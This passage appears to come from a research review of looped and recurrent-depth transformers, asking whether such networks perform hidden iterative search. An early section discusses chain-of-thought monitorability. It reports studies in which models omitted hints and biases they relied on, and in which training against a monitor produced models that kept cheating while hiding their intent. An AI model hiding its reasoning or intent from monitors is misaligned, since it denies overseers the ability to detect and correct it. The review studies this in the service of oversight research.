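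The three layers of DRC(3,3) store at least 96 numbers for each of 100 squares, or at least 9,600 in all. All of this information carries over to the next step, including half-built routes, competing routes and how strongly the agent favours each. A written token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, and it records only one continuation even if the language model had represented several.

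The cache weakens this contrast, because later tokens can read what the lower and middle layers computed about the alternatives, even if the model never wrote it down. But each such reading uses up a layer, so the model can't develop an unwritten idea indefinitely.

This affects how each system could search. The Sokoban agent extends many pieces of route at once and lets them compete over several moves. A language model can consider many options at once within a pass, but in a longer search it has to write down enough about each option to continue with it later. Its search would look more like a person working through branches on paper, thinking a short way ahead before writing each line.

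### Could a reader see the search?

Suppose a model reaches a fork in a maze where each branch runs for four squares. It might be able to check both branches in one pass and write only "go left", so a reader wouldn't see the comparison. Current evidence suggests that if each branch ran for 40 squares, the model would have to write down some points along the way, and most of the search would then appear in the text.

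The long part of a search is therefore easier to see than the reasons for its choices. A model might need only a step or two to apply a preference for one outcome over another, so the limit on serial steps doesn't force it to write that preference down. This matters for mesa-optimizers because the main worry about them is the objective that guides the search.

Experiments on how faithfully models describe their reasoning show a similar split. Brauer and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues, who added biasing features to the examples in a prompt and found that models gave plausible explanations that did not mention those features. Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models hints and found that the share of cases in which a model mentioned a hint it relied on was often below 20%. Copying a hint takes very little serial work, so these models did not need to write about it. Emmons and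 colleagues argue that when a task does require written reasoning, models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor unless they get substantial help.

There is also direct evidence that the written steps help produce the answer. He and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short on the 2024 AIME problems. With the first quarter, half and three quarters of its reasoning, the model solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems. These rates closely followed how often the kept part already contained the answer. If the model had known the answers from the start, cutting the reasoning should have mattered much less. Brauer and colleagues found that when DeepSeek V3 wrote out its solutions to the equations, each value became readable in the model's activity just before the model wrote it.

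But even when a model has to work through a problem in text, that text doesn't have to be legible. The theorems of He and colleagues hold equally for a chain of thought written in a private code. Brauer and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which heavy training against a monitor produced models that still cheated but hid their intent in reasoning that the monitor accepted. Sheffield and colleagues note that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They say the cause is unclear, but they think greater serial depth may have contributed, since OpenAI's public statements are consistent with Astra being two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

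## Do looped transformers learn iterative algorithms?

A looped transformer applies one block of layers several times in a forward pass, and each round starts from the previous round's output at every token. Results therefore return directly to the block's first layer, whereas a standard language model can send a finished result back to its first layer only by writing a token. A looped transformer has the attention of a language model, but like the recurrent toy networks, it uses the same weights in every round and can run extra rounds.

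A *k* × *L* network is a block of *k* layers looped *L* times. A 4 × 8 network computes 32 layers in sequence but stores the weights of only four. If *f* is the block and *h*ᵣ is the state after *r* rounds, then

*h*ᵣ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ᵣ)

An ordinary transformer with *kL* layers can reproduce any fixed number of rounds, so looping can matter because training may find different solutions and because the number of rounds can change after training.

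According to *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026), the first looped transformers were Universal Transformers, which Dehghani and colleagues introduced in 2018 with a mechanism for deciding when to stop. In 2023, Giannou and colleagues showed that looping can turn even a shallow transformer into a programmable computer, but did not settle whether training would find the weights this requires. According to *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026), Yang and colleagues found that looping helps a transformer emulate learning algorithms such as gradient descent, which fits data by repeated small corrections. The transformer applied these algorithms to examples in its prompt, for tasks such as linear regression and decision trees.

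### Loops and written tokens in theory

Any computation can be drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each step to the steps that use its result. The diagram's size is the number of steps, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of arrows. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) shows that a written chain of thought needs tokens in proportion to the size, because each token records one step. A looped transformer needs rounds in proportion to the depth, because each round can complete every step whose inputs are ready.

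A looped network can combine eight permutations in three rounds by pairing neighbours, which gives four products after the first round, two after the second and one after the third. A model that writes down each of these seven products needs seven tokens.

Xu and Sato prove that looped transformers running for on the order of log*ᵏ n* rounds can solve exactly the problems in TC*ᵏ*, the class for circuits of that depth with majority gates. A chain of thought with the same number of tokens stays within TC*ᵏ*⁻¹, which most likely contains fewer problems. The proof allows a different network for every input length, and the networks get wider as the problem grows, so it doesn't show that one set of weights can handle bigger problems by running for longer. The log-depth construction for graph reachability does use one set of weights in this way.

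Chain of thought has the advantage over looping when randomness helps. A model using chain of thought can sample its tokens, so it can run many random trials and pool the results, whereas the rounds of a loop are deterministic. Xu and Sato prove that chain of thought can estimate some quantities that looped transformers can't, assuming that some counting problems have fast randomised approximations but no fast deterministic ones. A looped transformer might therefore be worse at a search that relies on random trials.

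For deterministic reasoning, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, prove that a looped transformer can reproduce a chain of thought of *m* tokens in *m* rounds:

1. The prompt gets *m* blank tokens, one for each token that the original model would write.
2. In each round, the block runs the original model's layers over the whole text, and an attention step passes each position's output to the next position.
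3. A counter lets only one new blank position change in each round. The earlier ones keep their contents and the later ones stay blank.
4. A small network picks the most likely token and converts it into the numbers that represent that token, just as if the model had written it and read it back.

The construction needs a few extra layers and slightly longer internal vectors. It is inefficient because it fills one position per round, when a loop could update all of them. But it means that any deterministic search a transformer can write out could also run inside a looped transformer, without producing text that a person could read.

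Saunshi and colleagues also prove that a looped network can perform a different step in each round. A single looped layer can contain all *R* different layers of an ordinary transformer side by side and use a counter to switch on the right one each time. That layer has to be about *R* times as wide, so a narrow looped block is more likely to reuse one procedure. We still have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it does.

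### Equal depth, shared or separate weights

The Sudoku experiments on small recursive models lacked a comparison with untied transformers of equal depth. Saunshi and colleagues ran that comparison on three simpler tasks. In the first, the network adds up 32 three-digit numbers. In the second, it reads 256 letters, finds the previous occurrence of the last letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this for 32 hops. In the third, it solves artificial maths problems in which the values depend on one another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

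| Task | Separate layers | One layer looped to the same depth | One layer, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (depth 12) | 100.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 |
| 32 hops (depth 6) | 99.6 | 99.5 | 49.0 |
| Maths problems (depth 8) | 73.2 | 73.2 | 24.5 |

Performance on these tasks depends heavily on depth and hardly at all on whether the layers have separate weights. The hop result also shows that a round need not correspond to one step of the obvious procedure. Six rounds covered 32 hops, so the network presumably joined short jumps into longer ones, as the merging transformers did with routes. Saunshi and colleagues' construction for this task needs ⌊log₂ *p*⌋ + 2 rounds for *p* hops, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 32 hops it needs seven rounds, one more than the trained network used.

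Sesodia and colleagues found a larger difference between tied and untied networks. Their prompt lists the links of a one-way ring of 16 points in shuffled order, then gives a starting point and a number of steps from 1 to 15. The network has to name the point where those steps end. No network with a total depth of 8 or less learned the task. At a depth of 32, the 8 × 4, 4 × 8 and 2 × 16 networks succeeded in at least four of five training runs, but the 16 × 2 network and the one with 32 separate layers never did.

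The untied network's failure depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The next table shows how many of five runs learned all 15 distances.

| Training | 4 × 8 looped | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate 0.001, with layers 8, 16 and 24 also trained to give the answer | Not tested | 2 |

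So weight tying made learning less fragile, but the untied network could learn the task too. The comparison slightly favours the looped network, because its layers started out passing their input through unchanged, which Kohli and colleagues do to keep long loops stable, while the untied network had ordinary starting weights. This may explain some of the difference at the highest learning rate. On a ring of 32 points, neither kind did well. One looped run learned the first six distances, another learned one, and the third learned none, while each untied run learned only one.

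An ordinary transformer can get some of the benefit of weight tying without a loop. Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer language model with 1 billion parameters, adding a penalty that pushed each group of four layers to resemble the next. The model predicted text as well as one trained without the penalty, and it scored 36.4% on maths word problems, compared with 29.3%. After training, corresponding weights in successive groups had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, so this fixed-depth model was close to repeating one block.

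### Combining stored facts

If ordinary transformers fail at two-hop questions because of the order in which their layers store facts, looping the layers should help, because the second pass can use the same stored facts as the first.

Kohli and colleagues tested this with 40,000 invented facts linking 2,000 entities. They trained four-layer networks on every fact but kept 5% of the facts out of the two-hop training questions. Neither a network that ran its layers once nor one with eight separate layers ever learned to combine these held-out facts. The eight-layer network found the intermediate entity but could not take the second hop. Networks that ran their layers two, four or eight times learned to take both hops. The four-loop network had memorised its training questions after about 100 passes through the data. It then learned to answer new questions about familiar combinations, but it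 could combine the held-out facts only after about 10,000 passes.

*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for an ordinary looped transformer. The researchers built two separate sets of 500 entities and trained the network on all the individual facts in both sets, but on two-hop questions from only the first. A network looped twice answered 71.1% of new questions about the first set and 8.3% about the second. A version with separate layers instead of a loop scored below 20% on the first set and about 0% on the second.

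The looped network had nearly always found the right intermediate entity by the end of the first round. If it had produced a token at that point, it would have named that entity with almost complete certainty. But the vector it passed to the second round had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector that represents the same entity in the input. The block had learned to look up facts about entities in their input form, and its own output didn't match that form. When Fu and colleagues replaced half of the passed-on vector with the entity's input vector, without retraining, accuracy on both sets rose to almost 100%.

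Their DiscoLoop design builds this repair into the network. After each round, it averages the input vectors of all possible tokens, weighted by the network's probability of writing each one, and adds the result to the state. It solved two-hop questions about both sets almost perfectly. On three-hop questions about the second set, it reached roughly 65%, while the ordinary looped network stayed near zero. In this task, the loop worked best when it passed on something close to a written token.

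Fu and colleagues describe their test as harder than Kohli and colleagues', because it holds out a whole separate set of entities instead of 5% of the facts about a single set. This may be why Fu and colleagues' ordinary looped network did so much worse. Shorter training may also have contributed, since they stopped after 3,000 passes through their data, while Kohli and colleagues' two-loop network needed about 7,000 passes through a larger dataset.

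### Running for more rounds than in training

The recurrent maze solvers could solve bigger mazes by running for longer. Kohli and colleagues tested looped transformers for the same ability by training them on progressively longer chains of facts. A network trained with eight rounds learned chains of up to 16 hops, and running it for extra rounds after training extended this to 24. With six rounds, the limit was 13 hops in training and 17 with extra rounds. Networks trained with four rounds or fewer gained nothing from running longer.

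The eight-round network had also trained on longer chains, so Kohli and colleagues repeated the test with training chains of at most 12 hops. With extra rounds, the six-round network then reached 14 hops and the eight-round network reached 19. A network trained with a random number of rounds, between two and eight, also reached 19. When Kohli and colleagues let the training chains grow as long as each network could learn, the network trained with random rounds went further than any with a fixed number.

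The randomly varied network spent most of its training learning the step. It needed more than 1.3 million weight updates to learn chains of up to four hops, but very few more to reach 19 hops. The network seems to have learned a general rule that it then reuses, which weight tying should encourage.

Beyond about 15 rounds, however, extra rounds no longer improved the randomly varied network on longer chains. In every network, the right answer's lead over the next-highest-scoring answer first grew and then shrank as the rounds continued. The lead was smaller to begin with on longer chains, so the networks failed on those sooner. Supplying the input again in every round had largely prevented this overthinking in the maze solvers, but Kohli and colleagues found that it didn't here. This may be because a finished maze route can stay the same from round to round, whereas a network following a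 chain has to stop at the right hop.

Deciding when to stop is also difficult. A rule that ended the loop when the output stopped changing often did so too early, while the network's confidence was still low. Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring high confidence.

Longer runs helped on graphs too. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained a looped transformer to decide whether one point in a graph can reach another. It worked beyond the range of its training examples, where fixed-depth models barely did. The graph's links controlled which points could attend to each other, so the design supplied much of the step that the loop had to repeat. Training the wider networks to give the right output at every step consistently made them worse beyond the training range.

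Fu and colleagues did not test DiscoLoop on more hops than it was trained on, and Sesodia and colleagues did not run their networks for more rounds than in training. So the clearest evidence that extra rounds extend a looped transformer's reasoning is an increase from 16 hops to 24. By comparison, the best maze solver went from 9 by 9 mazes to 201 by 201.

### What happens in each round

Every intermediate point in the ring task is known, so researchers can check each round. Sesodia and colleagues trained probes to read these points from the network's state after each layer, although the network's training had rewarded only the written text.

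For a walk of eight steps, the 4 × 8 network took about one step per round, though it spent two rounds on the first step and took two steps in a later round. In two of three runs, the 2 × 16 network also took about one step per round, finished by round 12 and did nothing in the remaining rounds. The 8 × 4 network had too few rounds for this, so it took several steps in each. The networks had learned a repeated step whose size suited the number of rounds available.

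The untied 32-layer network worked differently, even when it had learned the task. On four-step walks, almost none of the points became readable before layer 25, and then they appeared in quick succession over the last few layers. This supports the idea that tied networks tend towards step-by-step procedures, but an untied network can learn one too. When three of its middle layers were also trained to give the answer, it developed a similar but less regular progression.

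To test whether the looped network uses these points, Sesodia and colleagues replaced its state at the answer position with the state from a second prompt, which had the same ring but a different start. In two of three runs, replacing the state after round 2 made the network give the second prompt's answer every time. In the third run, the replacement had this effect only when made after round 6. The network therefore finishes the walk that the copied state belongs to.

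A harder version of the test, in which the second prompt had a different ring, was much less successful. If the state holds only the current position, the network should continue from that position along its own ring. It did so more often than chance in only one of five runs, and in at most 19% of cases. The state may therefore contain more than a position, such as information about the rest of the route. One of the 2 × 16 networks answered 99% of eight-step questions even though the probes could not read points 2 to 7 at all. So some looped networks solve even this simple task in a way that nobody has yet worked out.

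### Repeating a step or searching?

Following a ring involves no search in the sense used for the Sokoban agents, because each point has only one outgoing link and the network has no alternatives to compare. The one choice available is direction, since twelve steps forward on a 16-point ring lead to the same place as four steps back, and the network missed the shorter route. When Sesodia and colleagues checked one of their 2 × 16 networks on this case, they could read all twelve points of the forward route but found only weak traces of the backward one. The steps in addition and in chains of facts are also fixed in advance.

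Xu and Sato trained looped transformers on two tasks closer to search: reachability in directed graphs of 32 points, and edit distance, which is the lowest total penalty for the edits that turn one string of letters into another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on these tasks and on combining 64 permutations.

| Task | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
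| Combining permutations | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reachability | 80.8 | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Edit distance | 57.3 | 72.9 | 86.2 | 90.7 |

Combining 64 permutations in pairs takes six rounds, so the sudden jump fits the theory well. Models that wrote out their steps needed 32 tokens for the same task, only half the length of the list. This supports the suspicion that He and colleagues' models failed with shortened chains because of how they were trained.

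Reachability requires a network to follow branches, including dead ends. The number of rounds needed for high accuracy grew only logarithmically with the size of the graph, as it would if the network joined short paths into longer ones. But the network doesn't have to choose a route to answer yes or no, and it can probably get many questions right without following long paths, since its accuracy was 80.8% after two rounds.

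Edit distance is the task closest to a search that evaluates its options. The standard method fills in a table, comparing the costs of deleting, inserting or substituting a letter at each entry and keeping the lowest. If a looped transformer learned this method, it would be weighing alternatives by their predicted cost, which the Sokoban agent doesn't seem to do. But Xu and Sato measured only accuracy, and a network that is right nine times in ten may be using a good approximation instead.

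The small recursive models HRM and TRM can solve mazes with more than one valid route, but Rodrigues and Kang's probes didn't reveal how HRM does it. Sesodia and colleagues have stronger evidence of what their networks do in each round, but their task involves no choices.

Saparov and colleagues already have a method for tracing how an untied transformer merges routes through graphs that require up to 20 steps of lookahead. It would be fairly easy to train a looped transformer on the same graphs and test whether tied weights make merging more reliable, and whether extra rounds let the model look further ahead than its training required.

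## What happens inside recurrent-depth language models?

Researchers trained the small looped transformers on one artificial task at a time, so they knew which intermediate results to look for. A recurrent-depth language model is a looped transformer pretrained on a large amount of text. It has to use the same loop to recall facts, choose words and solve problems, and its training doesn't specify what each round should compute. If iteration makes networks likely to learn to search, these models are a natural place to look for it in language models.

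### How Huginn produces a token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, which they describe as the first recurrent-depth language model of its size. It has 3.5 billion parameters and produces each token in four stages:

1. Two entry layers turn the text into a set of vectors, *e*.
2. The model fills its working state, *s*₀, with random numbers.
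3. A core of four layers, *R*, reads the text vectors and the current state and produces a new state. The model repeats this for *r* rounds, so that *s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁).
4. Two exit layers turn the final state into a probability for each possible next token.

The depth is 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, so 32 rounds make 132 layers in sequence from only eight layers of weights.

The design follows the deep-thinking maze solvers. Supplying *e* in every round is the same idea as recall, and the random starting state stops the model from relying on where it began. For each batch of training text, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of rounds at random, with an average of about 32. Most draws were below the average and a few were much higher. They traced errors back through only the last eight rounds, which kept memory use constant. The model trained on about 800 billion tokens of text, a large share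 of it code and mathematics.

Two training runs failed before one worked. In the first, each round made the states of different tokens more alike, until the model predicted the same state for every token. The second run avoided this problem, but the model learned to ignore the incoming state. It predicted text equally well with 1 round or 32, which shows that a model can have a loop and gain nothing from it. The researchers fixed this by changing how the layers rescale their values and lowering the learning rate.

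### Which tasks improve with more rounds

The table shows Huginn's percentage of correct answers on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give 25%.

| Test | 1 round | 4 rounds | 8 rounds | 16 rounds | 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 47.1 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 34.9 | 57.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
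| HellaSwag (finishing a description) | 29.3 | 36.1 | 45.1 | 48.7 | 65.2 |

The model needs about eight rounds to recall science facts, but using 32 still helps with harder science questions. The late jump in its HellaSwag score is doubtful because, according to the same paper, the model nearly reaches its best score on that test after eight rounds. The table may mix two ways of scoring the test.

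The most striking improvement was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems for which the model wrote out solutions. It solved none with one round and between 35% and 42% with 32 rounds, depending on how strict the answer matching was. However, the model almost never ran for a single round in training, so its exit layers had little training in decoding such an early state. The score of zero is therefore not evidence that these problems need many rounds.

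Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that ran the core only once. After 180 billion tokens, it solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 9% to 10% for the looped version. The looped version computed 132 layers and the single-pass version computed eight, so the result shows that depth helps without showing that repeating the same block does. The Sudoku experiments on small recursive models have the same weakness.

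The number of useful rounds also grew with the number of worked examples in the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 rounds when the prompt contained only the question. With one worked example it stopped improving at around 20 rounds, and with 25 to 50 examples at around 32. We would expect this if later rounds combine information that earlier ones have gathered, although it doesn't show how they combine it.

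### Ouro: more text and fewer rounds

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn was trained on. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, with 24 and 48 layers. Each runs its whole stack of layers four times, which makes 96 or 192 layers in sequence. Ouro has no separate entry or exit layers, and the text enters only at the start of the first round. The researchers began with eight rounds but cut them to four when training became unstable.

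Ouro makes a prediction after every round and is trained on all of them. A small learned gate estimates whether another round is worthwhile. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model answered about 66% of questions correctly when it stopped after an average of 2.5 rounds, compared with 67% when it used all four.

Running Ouro for more rounds than it used in training doesn't improve accuracy much and eventually lowers it. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The "Thinking" versions had further training on written reasoning.

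| Model and test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |

The repaired maze solvers could run for hundreds of extra rounds and solve much larger mazes. Ouro's loop gives it more depth for its size, but the model hasn't learned a step it can repeat indefinitely.

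The 1.4-billion-parameter model solved 78.9% of the GSM8K problems with four rounds, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter base model. Running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes roughly as much computation as running 5.6 billion once, so the looped model needs less memory for its weights but not less computation. The two models were also trained on different data, so it is hard to attribute the difference in scores to the loop.

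Zhu and colleagues therefore ran controlled experiments on much smaller networks. In one, networks memorised invented biographies. Looped and ordinary networks both stored about two bits per parameter, so looping did not help them remember more. In another, networks had to evaluate arithmetic expressions (in which numbers wrap around at 23) without writing any intermediate results. All the networks in this table computed 12 layers in sequence.

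| Network | Up to 10 operations | Up to 16 operations | Up to 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |

On the longest expressions, the tightly looped networks did far better than the untied network. All had the same depth, so this comparison is better evidence that weight tying helps than anything measured on the large models. Tying should help on this task because an expression has the same structure at every level.

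### Adding a loop to a finished model

Developers can also add a loop to a model after ordinary training, a method called retrofitted recurrence. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined three models that McLeish and colleagues had converted this way from small Llama, OLMo and TinyLlama models. Each converted model has four layers before the loop, six or eight layers inside it, and four after it. The Llama version loops six layers, so 32 passes through the loop give it a total depth of 200 layers.

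The converted models start from the weights of fixed-depth transformers, which suggests that the gap between the architectures is narrower than the barrier argument implies. To explain why conversion might work, Geiping and colleagues cite research finding that the middle layers of ordinary language models are largely interchangeable, while the first and last layers do distinct jobs. The middle layers still need further training to work as a loop, so the conversions don't show that the original model was already iterating.

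### Is another round worth as much as another layer?

The answer depends on what researchers measure. Saunshi and colleagues pretrained language models that repeated a four-layer block between 1 and 12 times, and compared them with ordinary models of various depths. In both cases, accuracy followed a simple formula:

accuracy = *α* log *D* + *β*

Here *D* is the total depth, and *α* measures how much accuracy rises when depth increases. On simple tasks designed to isolate reasoning, *α* was 1.19 times as large for loops as for separate layers, so doubling the depth by looping helped slightly more than doubling it with new parameters.

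A scaling law published in 2026 gives a less favourable result for predicting text. *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schwethelm and colleagues compared models of equal depth and estimated a "recurrence-equivalence exponent" of 0.46. The natural reading is that repeating a block *r* times is worth about *r*^0.46 separate blocks, so four rounds would be worth about 1.9 blocks and 32 rounds about 4.9. The looped models predicted text worse for the same amount of training computation.

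These results are compatible if predicting text depends heavily on stored facts, which loops don't add, while reasoning tasks depend on applying what the model has stored. Huginn's results fit this explanation. It answered 38.2% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, but 49.2% when the prompt included a relevant fact. OLMo 2, a model without loops trained on five times as much text, improved less with the same help, from 46.2% to 53.4%.

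Some reported advantages of looping may come from an unfair comparison. Suppose one network is trained with eight rounds of a small block, and another with two rounds of a block four times as large. If both are then run for eight rounds, the first is running at its training length and the second at four times its own. Viakhirev and colleagues trained small networks that split their depth differently between block size and number of rounds, and compared them at equal multiples of their training length, which also equalised the computation. Looping then had no advantage in evaluating Boolean circuits and a smaller one in following a chain of pointers.

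### Carrying results from one token to the next

Huginn applies the same weights repeatedly and can run for extra rounds, but it normally doesn't carry its state from one token to the next, because each token starts from a new random state. The cache doesn't make up for this, since each round reads only what the same round computed for earlier tokens.

Geiping and colleagues found that they could carry state from one token to the next without retraining the model. When they started each token from the previous token's final state, the model needed one or two fewer rounds to settle. A finished result could then return to the bottom of the core without passing through a written token, as it does in the Sokoban agent.

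A memory-saving method in Ouro creates a similar route. Keeping a separate cache for each of the model's four rounds takes four times as much memory as an ordinary cache. Zhu and colleagues found that, while writing an answer, Ouro could keep only the last round's cache and let every round read it. Its score fell from 78.92% to 78.85% on GSM8K and from 82.4% to 80.4% on MATH-500.

With this cache, the first round at a new token can read what the fourth round computed at the previous one. Information can then pass through three more rounds, or 72 layers in the smaller model, before the next token reads it. The longest route that doesn't pass through the written text would grow by 72 layers with every token. Ouro was not trained with this shortcut, so there is no reason to think it uses the route to continue a plan. But a developer might train a model this way just to reduce memory use, and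 that would give the model something much closer to the Sokoban agent's memory.

### What it means for a loop to settle

Blayney and colleagues tested whether looped language models settle at a fixed point, as Bansal and colleagues thought their maze solver did. They studied Huginn, the converted Llama, the smaller Ouro model and Parcae, which has 770 million parameters. They ran the models on 256 maths problems from GSM8K and measured how far the state after each layer was from its value after 128 rounds. The states quickly approached their final values in every model except Ouro, where they kept drifting.

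A recurrent block can keep computing after its output has stopped changing from round to round. Blayney and colleagues prove that when the whole block reaches a fixed point, the state after each layer also settles at a fixed value, which may differ between layers. Suppose a block has two layers and its state is a single number, which the first layer halves and the second increases by 3. Starting from 0, the state goes to 0 and then 3 in the first round, to 1.5 and 4.5 in the second, and to 2.25 and 5.25 in the third. It approaches a cycle in which the first layer turns 6 into 3 and the second turns 3 back into 6.

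The same example shows why models like Huginn supply the text in every round. If the second layer adds *e*, a number that represents the text, instead of 3, the block settles at 2*e* whatever the starting state, so its answer depends on the text. If the text set only the starting state and later rounds only halved it, the state would shrink toward 0 for every text. Blayney and colleagues found that, in untrained 12-layer networks, loops without this repeated input were unstable under every arrangement of layers they tried.

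The halving in the example represents the fraction of the old state that survives each round. Blayney and colleagues trained versions of a 140-million-parameter Parcae model with this fraction fixed, using at most 16 rounds. When the fraction was 0.25, the model's text predictions held steady beyond 16 rounds. When it was 1, so that the old state never faded, predictions got worse after the 16th round. Stability therefore lets a model run extra rounds safely, but doesn't necessarily make those rounds useful.

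Geiping and colleagues had reported some more unusual patterns in Huginn. The state at the token "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette moved in a loop instead of settling, and the state at the word "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction. They suggested that the model might use the drift to count rounds. Blayney and colleagues later checked every token in the GSM8K test set and found that only about 0.02% failed to settle. Adding a long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots raised this to 0.14%. The exact rates depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye, but these patterns are evidently too rare to be how the model usually solves maths problems.

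### The same stages in every round

Ordinary language models tend to process text in stages. Early layers often mix information between tokens, middle layers hold the representations most useful for other tasks, and late layers refine the choice of the next token. To test how looping changes this order, Blayney and colleagues took three measurements at every layer in every round. They measured how widely attention spread over earlier tokens, trained linear probes to answer multiple-choice questions, and applied the model's own output layer to the current state to see which answer scored highest.

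In most of the models, a single round resembled a complete pass through a comparable ordinary model, and the next round repeated the same sequence. Ouro's attention patterns resembled those of the Llama models, although Ouro had been trained with a loop from the start. In later rounds, its early layers partly undid the previous round's work by turning a state that was ready for token prediction back into a more general one. The converted models kept the stages of their original models, with the core repeating the middle ones. Huginn was an exception, since its attention did not match that of any known ordinary model.

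This suggests that a round is more like rereading the problem than taking one elementary step, such as "extend the route by one square". Huginn's probes also fit this interpretation, since they became much better at picking the answer over roughly the first ten rounds and then levelled off. This gradual improvement could come from revising a single answer, and we can't tell from the measurements whether the model considers several.

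Repeated stages also don't rule out search. The Sokoban agent's three layers do different jobs, and repeating them lets it extend and prune a plan. The stages Blayney and colleagues measured are so general that a model's attention could follow the same pattern whether it was searching or refining one guess.

### Do the rounds correspond to reasoning steps?

If Huginn solves a two-step problem one step at a time, the intermediate result should become prominent in its state before the final answer does. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this order by converting the state into a ranking of possible tokens and tracking the ranks of the intermediate result and the final answer through the rounds. They found only limited evidence of it. What they could read from the state also depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method, so a result that looked clear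 at one point in the loop could be absent at the next.

Lu and colleagues also found that adding rounds brought only marginal gains and left Huginn far behind models that write out their reasoning. This is compatible with the large gains that Geiping and colleagues report, because a model can improve greatly up to the number of rounds it needs to work at all and very little after that. The failure to find intermediate results is harder to interpret, because Huginn may not compute them or may store them in a form that doesn't resemble any token.

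Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's rounds do affect its decisions. They asked it whether pairs of Quora questions meant the same thing, and compared its answers after each round. The answers after rounds 2 and 3 agreed on 55.1% of 1,000 pairs, and those after rounds 2 and 4 agreed on only 36.1%. Linear probes on the state at the end of one round could not reliably predict the answer after the next. The answers hardly changed after round 4.

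These results show that later rounds change the output, but not that those rounds involve reasoning about the question. On a yes-or-no question, two unrelated sets of answers that each split evenly would agree half the time. The answers after rounds 2 and 4 agreed only 36.1% of the time, so round 4 systematically reversed round 2's answers. This could happen if the model leaned towards "yes" after one round and "no" after the other. Measuring accuracy after each round on the same pairs would help to show whether the model's judgement improved or its bias changed.

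The released models do poorly on harder tests of sequential reasoning, so having a loop evidently doesn't give a language model a general procedure for following steps. Viakhirev and colleagues tested them on evaluating Boolean circuits and following pointers through a list in the prompt, with a few worked examples. The larger Ouro model got at most 64.2% of the circuits right, where guessing gives 50%, and at most 16.6% of the pointer questions, where always giving the most common answer gives 7.2%. Huginn did too badly on all three kinds of task in the study to be analysed further. The small looped transformers, which were trained only on similar tasks, did much better.

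### Why a settled state is ambiguous

A loop's state can stop changing for at least three reasons. A breadth-first search stops changing its records once it has visited every square it can reach. A model that keeps revising one answer settles when it detects no more errors. A loop that does no useful work may also settle, perhaps because the first pass produced the answer and later passes preserve it.

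*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) reports a case of the last possibility. In its Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer proposes an output and a smaller looped network refines it. An algorithm looks directly for the loop's fixed point instead of running a set number of rounds. One of these models, with 27 million parameters, solved 91.4% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% of a set of hard mazes. But as training went on, the first proposal moved closer to the fixed point, and the model could then run without the refinement with little loss of accuracy.

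In that case, the loop was useful during training but mostly redundant afterwards, because the part without a loop had learned to produce roughly what the loop would have reached. This is evidence that a network can get the benefit of an iterative procedure without iterating when it runs, but it doesn't show that the part without a loop carries out the same procedure in its separate layers.

Distinguishing the three explanations requires a problem with known alternatives and a look at the rounds before the state settles. Suppose a prompt describes a maze in which one branch reaches the goal after six squares and the other ends after five, and the model has to name the first move. The explanations make different predictions:

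| Test | Search | Refining one answer | Redundant loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for routes in the early rounds | Finds both branches before one wins | Finds one route, which changes over time | Finds the same answer from the start, or no route |
| Stop the loop early | Errors on long branches | Less accurate answers | No change |
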